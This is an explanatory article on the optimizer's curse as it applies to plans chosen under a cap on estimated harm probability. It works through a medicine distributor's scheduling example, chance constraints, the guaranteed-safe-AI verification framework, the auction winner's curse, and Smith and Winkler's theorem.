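# The optimizer's curse on estimated harm probabilities under a risk cap

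## Choosing plans under a cap on estimated harm

A risk cap is the highest probability of harm that someone choosing a plan will accept. Engineers and banks use such caps, and some AI researchers want to apply them to the actions of AI systems. For example, a distributor of medicines might have to supply forty hospitals through the winter. Its planning program compares ten thousand delivery schedules with different suppliers, routes and reserve stock. A world model, which is a mathematical or learned model that predicts a plan's consequences, estimates the probability that at least one hospital will run out of a critical drug under each schedule. The program discards every schedule for which this estimate is above 1% and picks the most useful of the rest, in this case the cheapest.

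The real chance of a shortage under that schedule can exceed the 1% cap, because no world model is right about every schedule. The program searched ten thousand of the model's outputs for a schedule that is cheap and looks safe, and schedules whose risk the model underestimates are more likely to be chosen. This is a version of what decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

### The planning rule

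The *true risk* of a plan, written p, is the probability of harm from it under the process that really governs the world. The *estimated risk*, written p̂ and read "p-hat", is the probability of harm that the world model assigns to it. The *cap*, written ε (epsilon), is the highest estimated risk at which the planner accepts a plan: 0.01 for the medicines. Some authors call ε the nominal bound. The planner's rule is then

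maximize estimated benefit, subject to p̂ ≤ ε,

and the plan that comes out of it is the *chosen plan*.

Operations researchers call a condition of this kind a chance constraint. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, trace the first one to work by Charnes and colleagues in 1958. In the standard form, a planner chooses a decision x before learning the value of a random quantity ξ, such as tomorrow's wind and electricity demand. A function f(x, ξ) is positive when something fails. The planner minimizes cost subject to P(f(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε, so the probability of avoiding failure must be at least 1 − ε. Geng and Xie write V(x) for the probability of failure, and the condition becomes V(x) ≤ ε.

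V(x) is the true risk p, which the planner does not know. The theory assumes only that ξ has some fixed probability distribution, which the planner need not know. Even if the planner knew the distribution, computing p would be difficult because it requires integrating over many variables, which is NP-hard (no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time). The only general method Geng and Xie suggest is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many values of ξ at random and counts the failures. The planner can therefore check only whether the estimate p̂ meets the cap, although the textbook condition applies to p.

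### What makes a probability "true"

When a planner puts the chance of a shortage at 1%, that figure may be a degree of belief, which can be reasonable given the evidence and still differ from p. Suppose floods close a supplier's factory in 4% of winters, but the distributor's records show no flood in sixty winters, which would happen about 9% of the time. The distributor may sensibly put the risk below 2%, but the hospitals still face the true risk of 4%.

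True risk only makes sense once someone has said what stays fixed (the schedule, the suppliers, the season) and what varies from one occasion to the next. For this particular winter, with every fact about the weather and the factory already settled, the true risk may be 0 or 1. Assuming a fixed distribution specifies what stays fixed and what varies, but that assumption sometimes fails.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. One concludes that it probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions. This is only probable even if conditions stay the same, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would pass the test 37% of the time. If human drivers then get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around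 them, the test miles no longer represent the traffic the car faces. Planners who doubt that they can identify one correct distribution sometimes require the chance constraint to hold for every distribution in some set. Geng and Xie call this an ambiguous chance constraint and note that it is generally harder to solve.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The self-driving car example comes from a paper in which Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of designs that they call guaranteed safe AI. They argue that testers who try to provoke an AI system into bad behaviour can find failures but can't tell how many they missed. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges that engineers built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures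 later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They want AI developers to offer a numerical guarantee, as builders of safety-critical systems do.

Such a guarantee needs three parts. The world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world outside it. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check whether the system meets the specification, and produces either a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

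In the paper's formal definition, a specification gives a number between 0 and 1 for each pairing of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible set. If the number is the probability of harm and the permissible set runs from 0 to ε, then the verifier's output is p̂ and ε is the cap. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how the AI system arrives at its proposals. A planner that submits plans in order of usefulness until one passes follows exactly the rule above.

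The paper also needs careful reading where it uses the word "true". It ranks verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. A level 9 verifier produces an upper bound on the true probability of failure, but the guarantee holds with respect to the world model. Even a perfect verifier therefore removes only the mistakes in getting from the world model to p̂, and doesn't correct differences between the world model and the world.

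Dalrymple and colleagues are aware of this and give a simple calculation. Suppose the world model has at most a probability q of being wrong at each step of an n-step plan. A plan that the verifier proves safe within the model then has at least a (1 − q)ⁿ probability of being safe in reality. If q is 0.1% and the plan has a hundred steps, this bound is 90.5%, so a plan with a proven risk of zero could have a true risk of almost 10%.

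They also answer the objection that the world may be too complicated to model well enough. First, developers can build their uncertainty into the guarantee by using a set of world models, or a probability distribution over them, instead of a single one. The Bayesian harm bound, which uses the worst plausible world model, is one attempt at this. Second, every approach to safety rests on assumptions that might be false, but with a world model they are at least written down. The second reply is a fair defence of having a world model, but it is not a reason to treat p̂ as though it were p.

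The practical results were modest by late 2026. The British research agency ARIA backs a programme on these lines with £59 million. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency had funded groundwork such as mathematical models of drug supply chains, and had dropped a planned second call for applications to physical systems in favour of cybersecurity. Programme director Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, still lists credible demonstrations on consequential systems among the things to produce before the programme ends in late 2027.

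One example of a specification in the same thesis is a cap on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing.

### Sampling error and model error

An estimated risk can miss the true risk for two quite different reasons, and the remedies differ as well.

*Sampling error* comes from using a finite number of observations or simulated runs. Suppose the world model simulates the winter perfectly, and a certain schedule leads to a shortage in 1.5% of simulated winters. The planner estimates this probability by running the simulator 1,000 times and counting the shortages. On average it counts 15, but in about 12% of such batches it counts ten or fewer, and the schedule passes even though it breaks the cap. The typical error is about 0.4 percentage points. It shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so 100,000 runs reduce it to 0.04 points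 and the schedule almost never passes. However, more runs take more computing time, and testing ten thousand schedules with 100,000 runs each requires a billion simulated winters.

*Model error* arises because the world model itself is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a standard calculation from safety engineering: if two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Suppose a schedule relies on one supplier, with a second as backup, and each fails in one winter out of ten. The world model multiplies the two rates and outputs 1%, just inside the cap. But both suppliers buy the same ingredient from the same factory. If they fail only when that factory closes, they always fail together, and the true risk is 10%. Another billion runs would not help, since they would only give the 1% to more decimal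 places.

The distinction is slightly less clear for a model fitted to data. Such a model also has sampling error from its training records, which more records would reduce but more simulated runs would not. More records may even expose a model error, if they include winters in which both suppliers failed and somebody checks whether the model allows for that.

### Why the chosen plan ends up near the cap

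The damage an error does depends on how close the chosen plan's estimated risk is to the cap. A cap is *binding* when it excludes plans the planner would otherwise prefer, so that the choice falls at or near the cap. If the cheapest schedule has an estimated risk of 0.2%, a cap of 1% is not binding, because the planner would have chosen the same schedule without it.

Plans with greater benefits usually carry greater risk. Suppose a reserve of 20 days' stock has an estimated risk of 0.1%, and each three-day cut to the reserve saves £150,000 and doubles the estimated risk. The estimated risk is then 0.2% at 17 days, 0.4% at 14 days and 0.8% at 11 days. Another cut would raise it to 1.6%, above the 1% cap, so the planner stops at 11 days, having saved £450,000. If the planner can set the reserve to any length, it cuts it to a little over ten days, where p̂ is exactly 1%.

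The same reasoning works without these numbers. If a planner can move from a plan well under the cap toward a more useful plan beyond it in small steps that each add some benefit, the first plan isn't the best one available, because one step adds benefit and still leaves p̂ below ε. The same is true of any plan with room for another step under the cap. The argument fails when the planner has only a few very different plans, since the best acceptable one may then be far below the cap, or when more benefit doesn't require more risk. A longer list of candidates tends to make the steps smaller and bring the chosen plan closer to the cap.

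Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, to relieve the pressure of optimization. A cap is such a specification, since a schedule at 0.8% passes and the planner gains nothing on the safety side by lowering it to 0.7%. But the pressure to cut costs remains and pushes the choice back up to the cap. The field's terminology also favors plans near the cap. Geng and Xie call a solution "conservative" when its probability of failure is far below ε or its cost is far above the optimum, which in effect treats unused risk as waste.

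A plan whose estimated risk is at the cap leaves no margin for underestimation. With a cap of 1%, a schedule with an estimated risk of 0.1% stays under the cap even if its true risk is nine times the estimate, but a schedule estimated at exactly 1% exceeds the cap if the world model has underestimated its risk at all. If the world model underestimates the risk of such schedules as often as it overestimates it, and is never exactly right, half of them exceed the cap. The share is higher if the search tends to favour schedules whose risk the model underestimates.

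## The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

Oil companies encountered this kind of selection in the 1960s when bidding for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Economists and management researchers later found the same pattern in choices made without an auction. In 2006 two decision analysts named it the optimizer's curse and proved that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased.

### Bids for oil leases

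In the early 1960s the American company Atlantic Refining won almost every lease it bid for at one government sale, and paying for them strained its budget for a couple of years. Ed Capen, a geophysicist there, recalled the episode in AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists. The company then overcorrected. The geologists lowered their estimates of success, the geophysicists reduced the size of the targets, and a researcher named Bill Campbell had already taken off about 30%. At the next sale the company bought nothing. Campbell and his colleague Bob Clapp then simulated the bidding with 20,000 trials, and the company came to offer about 30% of what it thought a lease was worth, depending on the competition and the uncertainty.

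Capen, Clapp and Campbell published their reasoning in the 1971 article that introduced the term "winner's curse". *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) sets out the argument. Suppose an oil tract is worth the same to every company, and the estimates of the companies' experts average out to its true value. Individual estimates still differ widely, because it's hard to tell how much oil lies under a tract. The company with the highest estimate will tend to bid the most, so companies tend to win the tracts they have overvalued. The more companies bid, the more the winner is likely to have overvalued the tract. A mathematical model in *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) supported their hypothesis and showed that it holds much more generally.

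Thaler describes two ways a winner can suffer. It may pay more than the tract is worth and lose money, or it may make a smaller profit than its experts led it to expect. Studies of Gulf leases disagree about whether winners lost money. Mead and colleagues examined 1,223 leases from 1954 to 1969, found that 62% were dry, and calculated an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Hendricks and colleagues used a lower discount rate and different oil prices, and concluded that the companies made money. Even so, 12 of the 18 frequent bidders in their study would have earned more by scaling down all their bids.

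Experiments give a cleaner test, because the experimenter knows what the prize is worth. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8. Thaler reports that the students' average estimate was $5.13, well below the true value, but the average winning bid over 48 auctions was $10.01, about $2 above it.

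### Choices without an auction

A company can be disappointed in much the same way without any rivals, as Keith Brown pointed out in 1974 for capital projects. As Thaler summarizes it, a firm that considers many projects and adopts a few will tend to earn less from them than it projected, even if its projections for the whole set were unbiased. Rasmusen (1992) develops the same idea in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*. A firm doesn't adopt projects with low estimates, so its results include few underestimated projects to offset the overestimated ones.

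Managers had noticed the disappointing results but explained them differently. Rasmusen cites a survey of financial officers at large American firms, 80% of whom thought the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high. Of these officers, 37% believed the exaggeration was intentional and 36% blamed inexperience. Brown's explanation does not depend on either cause, although all three can operate at once.

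In 1984, Harrison and March extended the idea to decisions in general. They used the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between an option's actual value and the decision maker's estimate of it. According to Thaler, they showed that this surprise tends to be unpleasant when a decision involves great uncertainty or many alternatives. For example, a university department that interviews more candidates will hire a better one, but the new colleague will also be more likely to fall short of its expectations.

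*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its current name and argued that decision analysts did not understand it well. They ordinarily estimate the value of each option and recommend the one with the highest estimate, and this procedure produces the disappointment.

### Smith and Winkler's theorem

Each of n options has a true value v(i) and an estimated value v̂(i). Smith and Winkler use "true value" to mean what an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. The estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting study when the full calculation would cost millions. The full calculation could still rest on a wrong model of the world, so "true" has a weaker sense here than in "true risk". The theorem holds in either sense, as long as the estimates are unbiased relative to the same true values.

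An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the analysis equals the true value: E[v̂(i)] = v(i), with the true values held fixed. Let c be the chosen option, the one with the highest estimate. The theorem is then

E[v(c)] ≤ E[v̂(c)].

On average, the chosen option is worth at most what the decision maker estimated. The difference, E[v̂(c) − v(c)], is the *expected disappointment*.

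Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that takes only a few lines. Let b be the option with the highest true value. Since b is truly the best, v(c) ≤ v(b). Since c has the highest estimate, v̂(c) ≥ v̂(b). Therefore

v̂(c) − v(c) ≥ v̂(c) − v(b) ≥ v̂(b) − v(b).

The true values alone determine which option is b, so the last expression is the error in an unbiased estimate of one fixed option, and it averages zero. The first expression is never smaller than the last, so its average is at least zero, which proves the theorem.

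The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent, equally large or normally distributed. It also shows that the expected disappointment is zero only if the truly best option always has the highest estimate or ties for it.

### Why selection biases unbiased estimates

Smith and Winkler illustrate the theorem with three options that are all worth zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one. The decision maker chooses the option with the highest estimate, which averages 0.85. Since the option is worth zero, the expected disappointment is also 0.85. All three estimates fall below zero one time in eight, so the decision maker overestimates the chosen option seven times out of eight.

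Yet none of the three estimates is biased. The first option, for example, has the highest estimate in a third of all repetitions, and in those its estimate averages +0.85. In the other two thirds it averages −0.42, so the overall average is zero. The estimate is unbiased over all repetitions, but the decision maker acts on it only when it is the highest, which excludes the low estimates that would have balanced the high ones.

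A guarantee that holds for each fixed option need not hold for the chosen option, because the choice depends on the errors in the estimates. This can look like a contradiction even to people who know probability theory. One reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) commented that the effect had seemed to violate a basic rule about averages, until they realized that the chosen option is itself random.

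Gelman stresses that the decision maker hasn't necessarily made a bad decision. If the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, although the forecast of its value is too optimistic. If some estimates are noisier than others, the option with the highest estimate may not be the best choice, and Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates before comparing them. Excess optimism matters more under a risk cap, because the estimate determines whether a plan is acceptable.

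### What makes the disappointment larger or smaller

The more options there are, the further the highest estimate tends to lie above the true value. With independent normal errors and equal true values, the expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and about 3.85 for ten thousand. It rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit. If the medicine distributor's cost estimates had independent errors of about £40,000, and all the schedules truly cost the same, the schedule with the lowest estimate would on average cost about £34,000 more than estimated if there were three to choose from, and about £154,000 more if there were ten thousand.

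Equal true values are the worst case, because even perfect estimates would give no reason to prefer one option to another. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, and estimates that again had a standard deviation of one. The 2006 paper gave wrong figures for the disappointment in this case. A consultant, Tim Nieman, alerted them to the mistake, and Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) provides these results:

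| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

The disappointment falls slowly as the options move apart. At a separation of one standard deviation, the decision maker picks the best option almost three times out of four, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54. Ben-Haim's notes reprint the original figures, which are much too low (less than half the correct value at this separation).

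Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake to an error in their simulation and give no details. The original numbers match the highest estimate minus the true value of the best option, v̂(c) − v(b), which is the middle expression in the proof. This difference leaves out the value lost when the decision maker picks a worse option.

The bias also depends on the correlation between the errors. Suppose two schedules cost the same, and each estimate is equally likely to be £40,000 too high or £40,000 too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too low. The planner chooses the schedule with the lower estimate, so the chosen schedule costs on average £20,000 more than estimated. If both estimates are always wrong in the same direction, choosing the lower one introduces no bias. If they are always wrong in opposite directions, one estimate is always £40,000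 too low, and the planner always chooses that schedule.

Smith and Winkler expect positive correlation in practice, because estimates for different options often share an input. Different ways to develop an oil field might all depend on one estimate of the oil in the ground, and the distributor's schedules might all rely on one forecast of winter demand. If the forecast is wrong, every cost estimate is wrong, but an error that is the same for all the schedules doesn't affect the choice among them.

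### Four related ideas

People often confuse the optimizer's curse with the auction winner's curse, regression to the mean, overfitting and Goodhart's law. A simple example helps to separate them. Suppose the distributor compares three schedules, each of which would truly save £200,000. A simulator estimates each saving with an independent, unbiased, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is about £40,000. The distributor chooses the schedule with the highest estimate. That estimate averages £234,000, and the optimizer's curse is the £34,000 by which it exceeds the true saving on average.

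The auction winner's curse requires rival bidders, and this distributor has none. Suppose instead that three distributors bid for one contract, worth £200,000 to whichever wins it, and each makes a single estimate with the same kind of error. The highest estimate is again £34,000 too high on average, but now the selection is between firms, and each sees only its own estimate. Kagel and Levin, in *Winner's Curse*, emphasize that a bidder must account for what winning reveals, namely that its estimate was among the highest. The best bid also depends on the competition. Thaler notes that additional rivals are a reason to bid higher in order to win, but also to bid lower because the winner is more likely to have overestimated. A lone planner sees all the estimates and doesn't have to outbid anyone.

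**Regression to the mean** is the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a less extreme one. If the distributor ran the simulator again on the chosen schedule, with fresh random numbers, the new estimate would average £200,000 instead of £234,000. Rerunning the schedule with the lowest estimate would raise its average from £166,000 to £200,000. Rasmusen notes that regression is symmetric, but that a firm would reject the projects with low estimates anyway. Someone who acts only on the high estimates therefore experiences regression to the mean as the optimizer's curse. A distributor who picked one of the three schedules at random would still see extreme estimates regress, but would not be disappointed on average.

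**Overfitting** happens when a model fits chance features of the data used to build it, so it predicts new data less well. Suppose engineers fitted the simulator to five past winters and gave it so many adjustable settings that it reproduced a freak snowstorm as though it came every year. Its estimate for a schedule would then be wrong even if the distributor had only that schedule to consider. The simulator in the test case does not have this fault because its estimate of each schedule is unbiased.

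The two problems are still closely related. Fitting a model means searching possible settings for the one that best matches the records, so the chosen setting looks more accurate than it is. A planner who fits a model and then optimizes against it selects twice. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) studies this problem for rules that assign treatments to people. It notes that optimization can exploit a model's errors even if the model is highly accurate on its training data. An evaluation method that is unbiased for any single rule overestimates the performance of the rule that scores best on it.

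**Goodhart's law**, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. Suppose the simulator relies on the loading times that depots record, and the distributor promises a bonus to depots with fast times. Staff start recording times that are too short, and the estimated savings rise although the real ones don't. Using the measure to award bonuses creates this error, whereas the errors in the test case existed before anyone compared the schedules, and nobody reacted to the comparison. Some writers use Goodhart's law broadly enough to include the optimizer's curse, but if there were only one schedule, the expected disappointment from selection would be zero, while the bonus would still distort the estimate.

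## How selection acts on a risk cap

Smith and Winkler's theorem applies to the quantity that the decision maker maximizes. If the medicine distributor chose the schedule with the lowest estimated risk, and its estimates were unbiased, that schedule would on average be riskier than estimated. Under a cap, however, the distributor maximizes savings, and the estimated risk only determines which schedules are acceptable. The theorem's proof relies on the chosen option having the most favourable estimate. A schedule chosen under a cap often has one of the least favourable estimates that still pass, so a separate argument is required to conclude that it is riskier than estimated on average.

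### The argument

1. The planner accepts a plan if its estimated risk is no higher than the cap.
2. The estimates contain errors, and the errors differ from plan to plan.
3. Many of the most beneficial plans have a true risk above the cap.
4. Therefore, the chosen plan is more likely than a typical accepted plan to be one that the planner accepted by mistake.

Suppose the distributor compares 1,000 schedules under its 1% cap. A hundred of them are lean: they keep small reserves, cost less than all the others and have a true risk of 2%. The other 900 keep larger reserves and have a true risk of 0.5%. The world model underestimates risk enough to pass 10% of the lean schedules, and it passes 90% of the others. About 820 schedules pass, and about ten of these are lean, so a schedule drawn at random from the accepted ones has only a 1.2% chance of being lean and therefore over the cap. But the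 distributor takes the cheapest accepted schedule, which will be lean unless the model rejects all 100 lean ones. If the model's errors are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 38,000.

The general formula is short. Number the plans from the most to the least beneficial, and let a(k) be the probability that plan k passes. If the errors are independent and the planner knows the benefits exactly, the planner chooses plan k when it passes and every more beneficial plan fails:

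P(planner chooses plan k) = a(k) × (1 − a(1)) × … × (1 − a(k−1)).

If the m most beneficial plans all have a true risk above the cap, the planner chooses one of them if any of them passes, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − a(1)) × … × (1 − a(m)). Even if each plan has only a 10% chance of passing, seven such plans make a mistake more likely than not.

The first of two effects in this example is that plans are more likely to be accepted when their risk is underestimated, whether or not the planner then compares them. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, make the same point about budgets. Even if every cost estimate is unbiased, the strategies that pass a budget test are disproportionately those whose costs the planner underestimated. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates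 the effect for a single candidate whose true value misses the acceptance threshold by one standard deviation of the measurement error. The measurement is unbiased, but when the candidate passes, the measurement is too favourable by 1.53 standard deviations on average. For the distributor, a schedule with a true risk of 1.4% and a typical error of 0.4 percentage points would pass about 16% of the time, and its estimated risk in those cases would average about 0.8%.

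Testing laboratories face the same difficulty when they compare a measurement with a specification. UKAS, the British body that accredits these laboratories, explains in its guidance *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) why a simple acceptance criterion isn't a valid decision rule by itself.

Ranking by benefit also affects which schedule the distributor ends up with. It favors the cheap end of the list, where a schedule that passes is most likely to have passed by mistake. The ranking doesn't make the error for any particular schedule worse, because once a schedule has passed, the distributor chooses it if all the cheaper ones have failed, and their errors are independent of its own.

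### Cases in which the argument weakens or fails

If the cap would not bind under any error the model is likely to make, the estimates don't affect the choice, so the choice can't favour underestimates. But an error can make the cap seem not to bind. The cheapest schedule might have an estimated risk of 0.2% and a true risk of 3%, in which case the cap would have excluded it with an accurate estimate.

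Lam and Qian (2019), in *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty*, likewise note that the problem may not arise when the solution lies well inside the limit, but that the planner doesn't know in advance where it will lie. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*. They had an optimizer choose operating settings for a simulated chemical reactor and a simulated chemical plant, subject to a constraint that a model had learned from data. Even with a safety margin, the learned constraint was often too lenient at the chosen settings. They then added a penalty that pulled the choice toward a point well inside the true limit. In 28 of 30 runs at the strongest penalty, the learned constraint was never too lenient at the chosen settings.

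If every schedule on the list has a true risk below 1%, estimation errors cannot lead the distributor to break the cap. They can only cost money, by leading the distributor to reject some of the cheap schedules. Suppose instead that all ten thousand schedules have a true risk of 2%, and the distributor estimates each risk from a separate set of 1,000 simulated winters. The distributor should accept none of them, but about 1% will pass by luck, so roughly a hundred schedules that break the cap will appear acceptable.

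When benefit is unrelated to risk, the cheapest accepted schedule is in effect a random draw from the accepted ones. In the example with 1,000 schedules, it would break the cap 1.2% of the time. Some unsafe schedules are still accepted, but ranking by cost no longer favours them. If safer schedules also tend to be cheaper, the ranking makes choosing an unsafe one less likely.

Errors in the estimated benefit can also weaken the relationship. Kim and Jang used a simulator of sepsis patients that let them calculate the true cost and outcome of every treatment strategy. One of their rules chose the strategy with the best estimated outcome among those whose estimated average cost was within the budget. When they added noise to the estimated outcomes, the share of choices whose true average cost was over budget fell from 12.8% to 6.3%, because the noise sometimes moved the choice away from strategies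 near the budget limit. However, the loss in survival compared with the best strategy within the budget rose from 0.5 to 3.9 percentage points.

Selection does not add to an error that all plans share. Suppose the world model outputs exactly half the true risk for every schedule. The distributor is then unknowingly applying a cap of 2%, and the true risk of the chosen schedule may be close to 2%, but the model has misjudged that schedule by the same factor as all the others. The distributor could discover the error by measuring the true risk of any one schedule and correct it by doubling every estimate. A shared error in cost estimates would not change which schedule is cheapest, but the same kind of error in risk estimates changes which schedules pass, because the cap is a fixed number.

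Kim and Jang also tested a shared error by systematically underestimating the costs of all the treatment strategies. Under the rule that compares average cost with the budget, the chosen strategy was then truly over budget 28.9% to 88.7% of the time, depending on the size of the underestimate. The range was 6.8% to 12.8% when the added errors averaged zero.

A model's errors can differ between plans even without randomness. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) analyses a treatment that can be set anywhere from 0 to 1 and whose outcome has no noise. The true outcome peaks at a level t₀, but the fitted model has the wrong shape. The setting with the highest estimated outcome has an estimate of (1 + t₀)/2 times the true maximum, but its true outcome is zero. If t₀ is 0.8, the model predicts 90% of the best possible outcome and the planner gets nothing. The planner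 in this example is maximizing an outcome, but if a risk model has the wrong shape, its errors could likewise differ between lean and well-stocked schedules.

A planner can also exceed the cap without choosing between plans. Suppose the distributor has only one schedule and cuts its reserve of stock until the estimated risk reaches the 1% cap. If the true risk is 1.5 times the estimate at every reserve length, the true risk will be 1.5%. The distributor exceeds the cap because the model underestimates the risk and the distributor cuts the reserve until the estimate reaches the limit. It hasn't selected a favourable error, since the error is the same at every length.

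Selection has an effect again if the error varies from one reserve length to the next, as it does when each length gets its own batch of simulated winters. If the distributor simulates every length from twenty days down to five and takes the shortest that passes, it will tend to choose one whose batch happened to contain few shortages. Cutting the reserve a day at a time and stopping at the first failure instead favors a longer reserve, because one batch with unusually many shortages ends the search early.

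### Violation rate and excess risk

The damage can be measured in two ways. The *violation rate*, which Thind and colleagues call selected risk, is the share of planning problems in which the chosen plan's true risk is above the cap. The *excess risk* is how far the chosen plan's true risk exceeds the cap, as a difference or a ratio. For example, a schedule with a true risk of 1.5% under a 1% cap has an excess of 0.5 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

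A world model that leads to fewer violations can also lead to a higher average risk. Suppose that with one model the distributor chooses schedules with a true risk of 1.01% in half of its planning problems and 0.99% in the other half. With another model, it chooses schedules with a true risk of 0.9% in 95% of problems and 21% in the other 5%. The violation rate is 50% with the first model and 5% with the second, so a regulator who counted only violations would prefer the second, even though the hospitals' average risk is 1.9% with that model and 1.0% with the first.

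A violation rate also depends on what varies between planning problems. Thind and colleagues keep the learned model fixed and vary the objective, as when prices change from one season to the next. Lam and Qian consider repeated data collection, where each dataset would produce a different estimate. The two violation rates can differ greatly. If half the models the distributor might have built understate the risk of lean schedules, the violation rate over possible models is about 50%. But the distributor built only one model, and if it uses that model every winter, it may break the cap every time or never.

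*The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* defines "violation probability" as the probability that one given decision fails. This is the true risk p, so it differs from both measures.

### Why half the choices can break the cap

When plans are available at every level of risk, a binding cap leads to the choice of a plan whose estimated risk is ε. If the model overestimates and underestimates risk equally often, the true risk exceeds the cap in about half of these choices. Making the errors smaller doesn't lower this rate, because it depends only on how often the model underestimates the risk.

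How far the true probability exceeds the cap depends on the size of the error in the estimate. Suppose the distributor adjusts the reserve on its single schedule until p̂ is 1%, and the only error comes from simulating a finite number of winters. The typical error is about 0.3 percentage points with 1,000 winters and about 0.003 with ten million. With ten million winters, the distributor still breaks the cap about half the time, but only by a few thousandths of a percentage point, too little for any hospital to notice. Simulating more winters would not shrink an excess caused by model error in this way.

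Kim and Jang observed frequent but small violations with another of their rules, which caps the estimated probability of going over budget. The true probability exceeded the cap in up to 47.9% of individual choices, but exceeded it by more than a calculated allowance for estimation error in at most 0.40%. Averaged over repetitions, the true probability stayed within the cap in all 520 combinations of environment, cap and budget for which the rule accepted any strategy. The rule could suit someone who needs the long-run frequency of overruns to stay under the cap, but not someone who needs every choice to comply.

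Thind and colleagues measured violation rates of 37% to 51% in three engineering problems, but the rate need not be near half. They also construct a case in which the errors average zero and the violation rate can take any value from 0 to 100%. A decision consists of two numbers, u and v, each between 0 and 1, and it is truly acceptable if u + v is at most 1. The learned constraint ignores u and accepts any decision with v at most ½, which is the best fit available to a model that can't use u. Every objective improves as v rises, so the optimizer always sets v to ½. If the objective also improves as u rises, the optimizer chooses u = 1, which gives a total of 1.5 and breaks the true constraint. If it improves as u falls, the optimizer chooses u = 0 and stays well within the constraint. The violation rate is therefore the share of objectives that improve as u rises. The model's errors need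 to balance among the plans that the planner prefers, and balance over all possible plans doesn't guarantee this.

The violation rate also falls if there are gaps between the plans' true risks. Suppose the distributor can keep a reserve of either 11 days, with a true risk of 0.8%, or 8 days, with a true risk of 1.6%. With 1,000 simulated winters the 8-day reserve passes about 8% of the time, and with 10,000 it practically never does. Greater accuracy reduces the violation rate to zero here because errors much smaller than the gap can't bring an unsafe plan's estimate under the cap. Kim and Jang found no violations at their two tightest budgets, where only two or three strategies were truly within budget. Across all budgets, the rule based on average cost went over budget in 4.6% of choices among seven strategies and 8.0% among twenty-one, which fits the idea that a longer list has more plans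 near the limit to misjudge.

Lam and Qian conclude that a planner needs a safety margin to be reasonably confident of staying within the limit. *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints* (2007) gives conditions under which a planner who applies a stricter limit to the sampled problem will meet the required one with high probability.

Minimizing estimated risk, rather than capping it, creates a similar bias with different consequences. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain that when a planner minimizes an estimated loss, the chance that the true loss exceeds the estimate does not vanish as the data increase, although the chance that it exceeds the estimate by a fixed amount can shrink exponentially. A distributor that minimized estimated risk would therefore also be too optimistic about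 the schedule it chose. But it would choose a schedule with a high true risk only if that schedule's estimated risk were lower than those of safer ones, so the main harm would be to the accuracy of its forecast. A distributor that caps estimated risk gains nothing by choosing a schedule estimated at 0.3% over one at 0.9%, so it takes whichever is cheaper. A lean schedule then needs only an estimate under the cap, and each additional lean schedule on the list is another chance for one to pass by mistake.

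### Conditions for exceeding the cap

A true risk above the cap is thus a conditional result. For the chosen plan to break the cap at all, three things must be true together:

- At least one candidate has a true risk above the cap.
- The world model underestimates that plan's risk by enough for it to pass.
- The planner prefers it to every other plan that passes.

Selection makes the chosen plan worse than a typical accepted plan only if the errors also differ between plans and the more beneficial accepted plans are more likely to have passed by mistake. This usually happens when benefit rises with risk near the cap.

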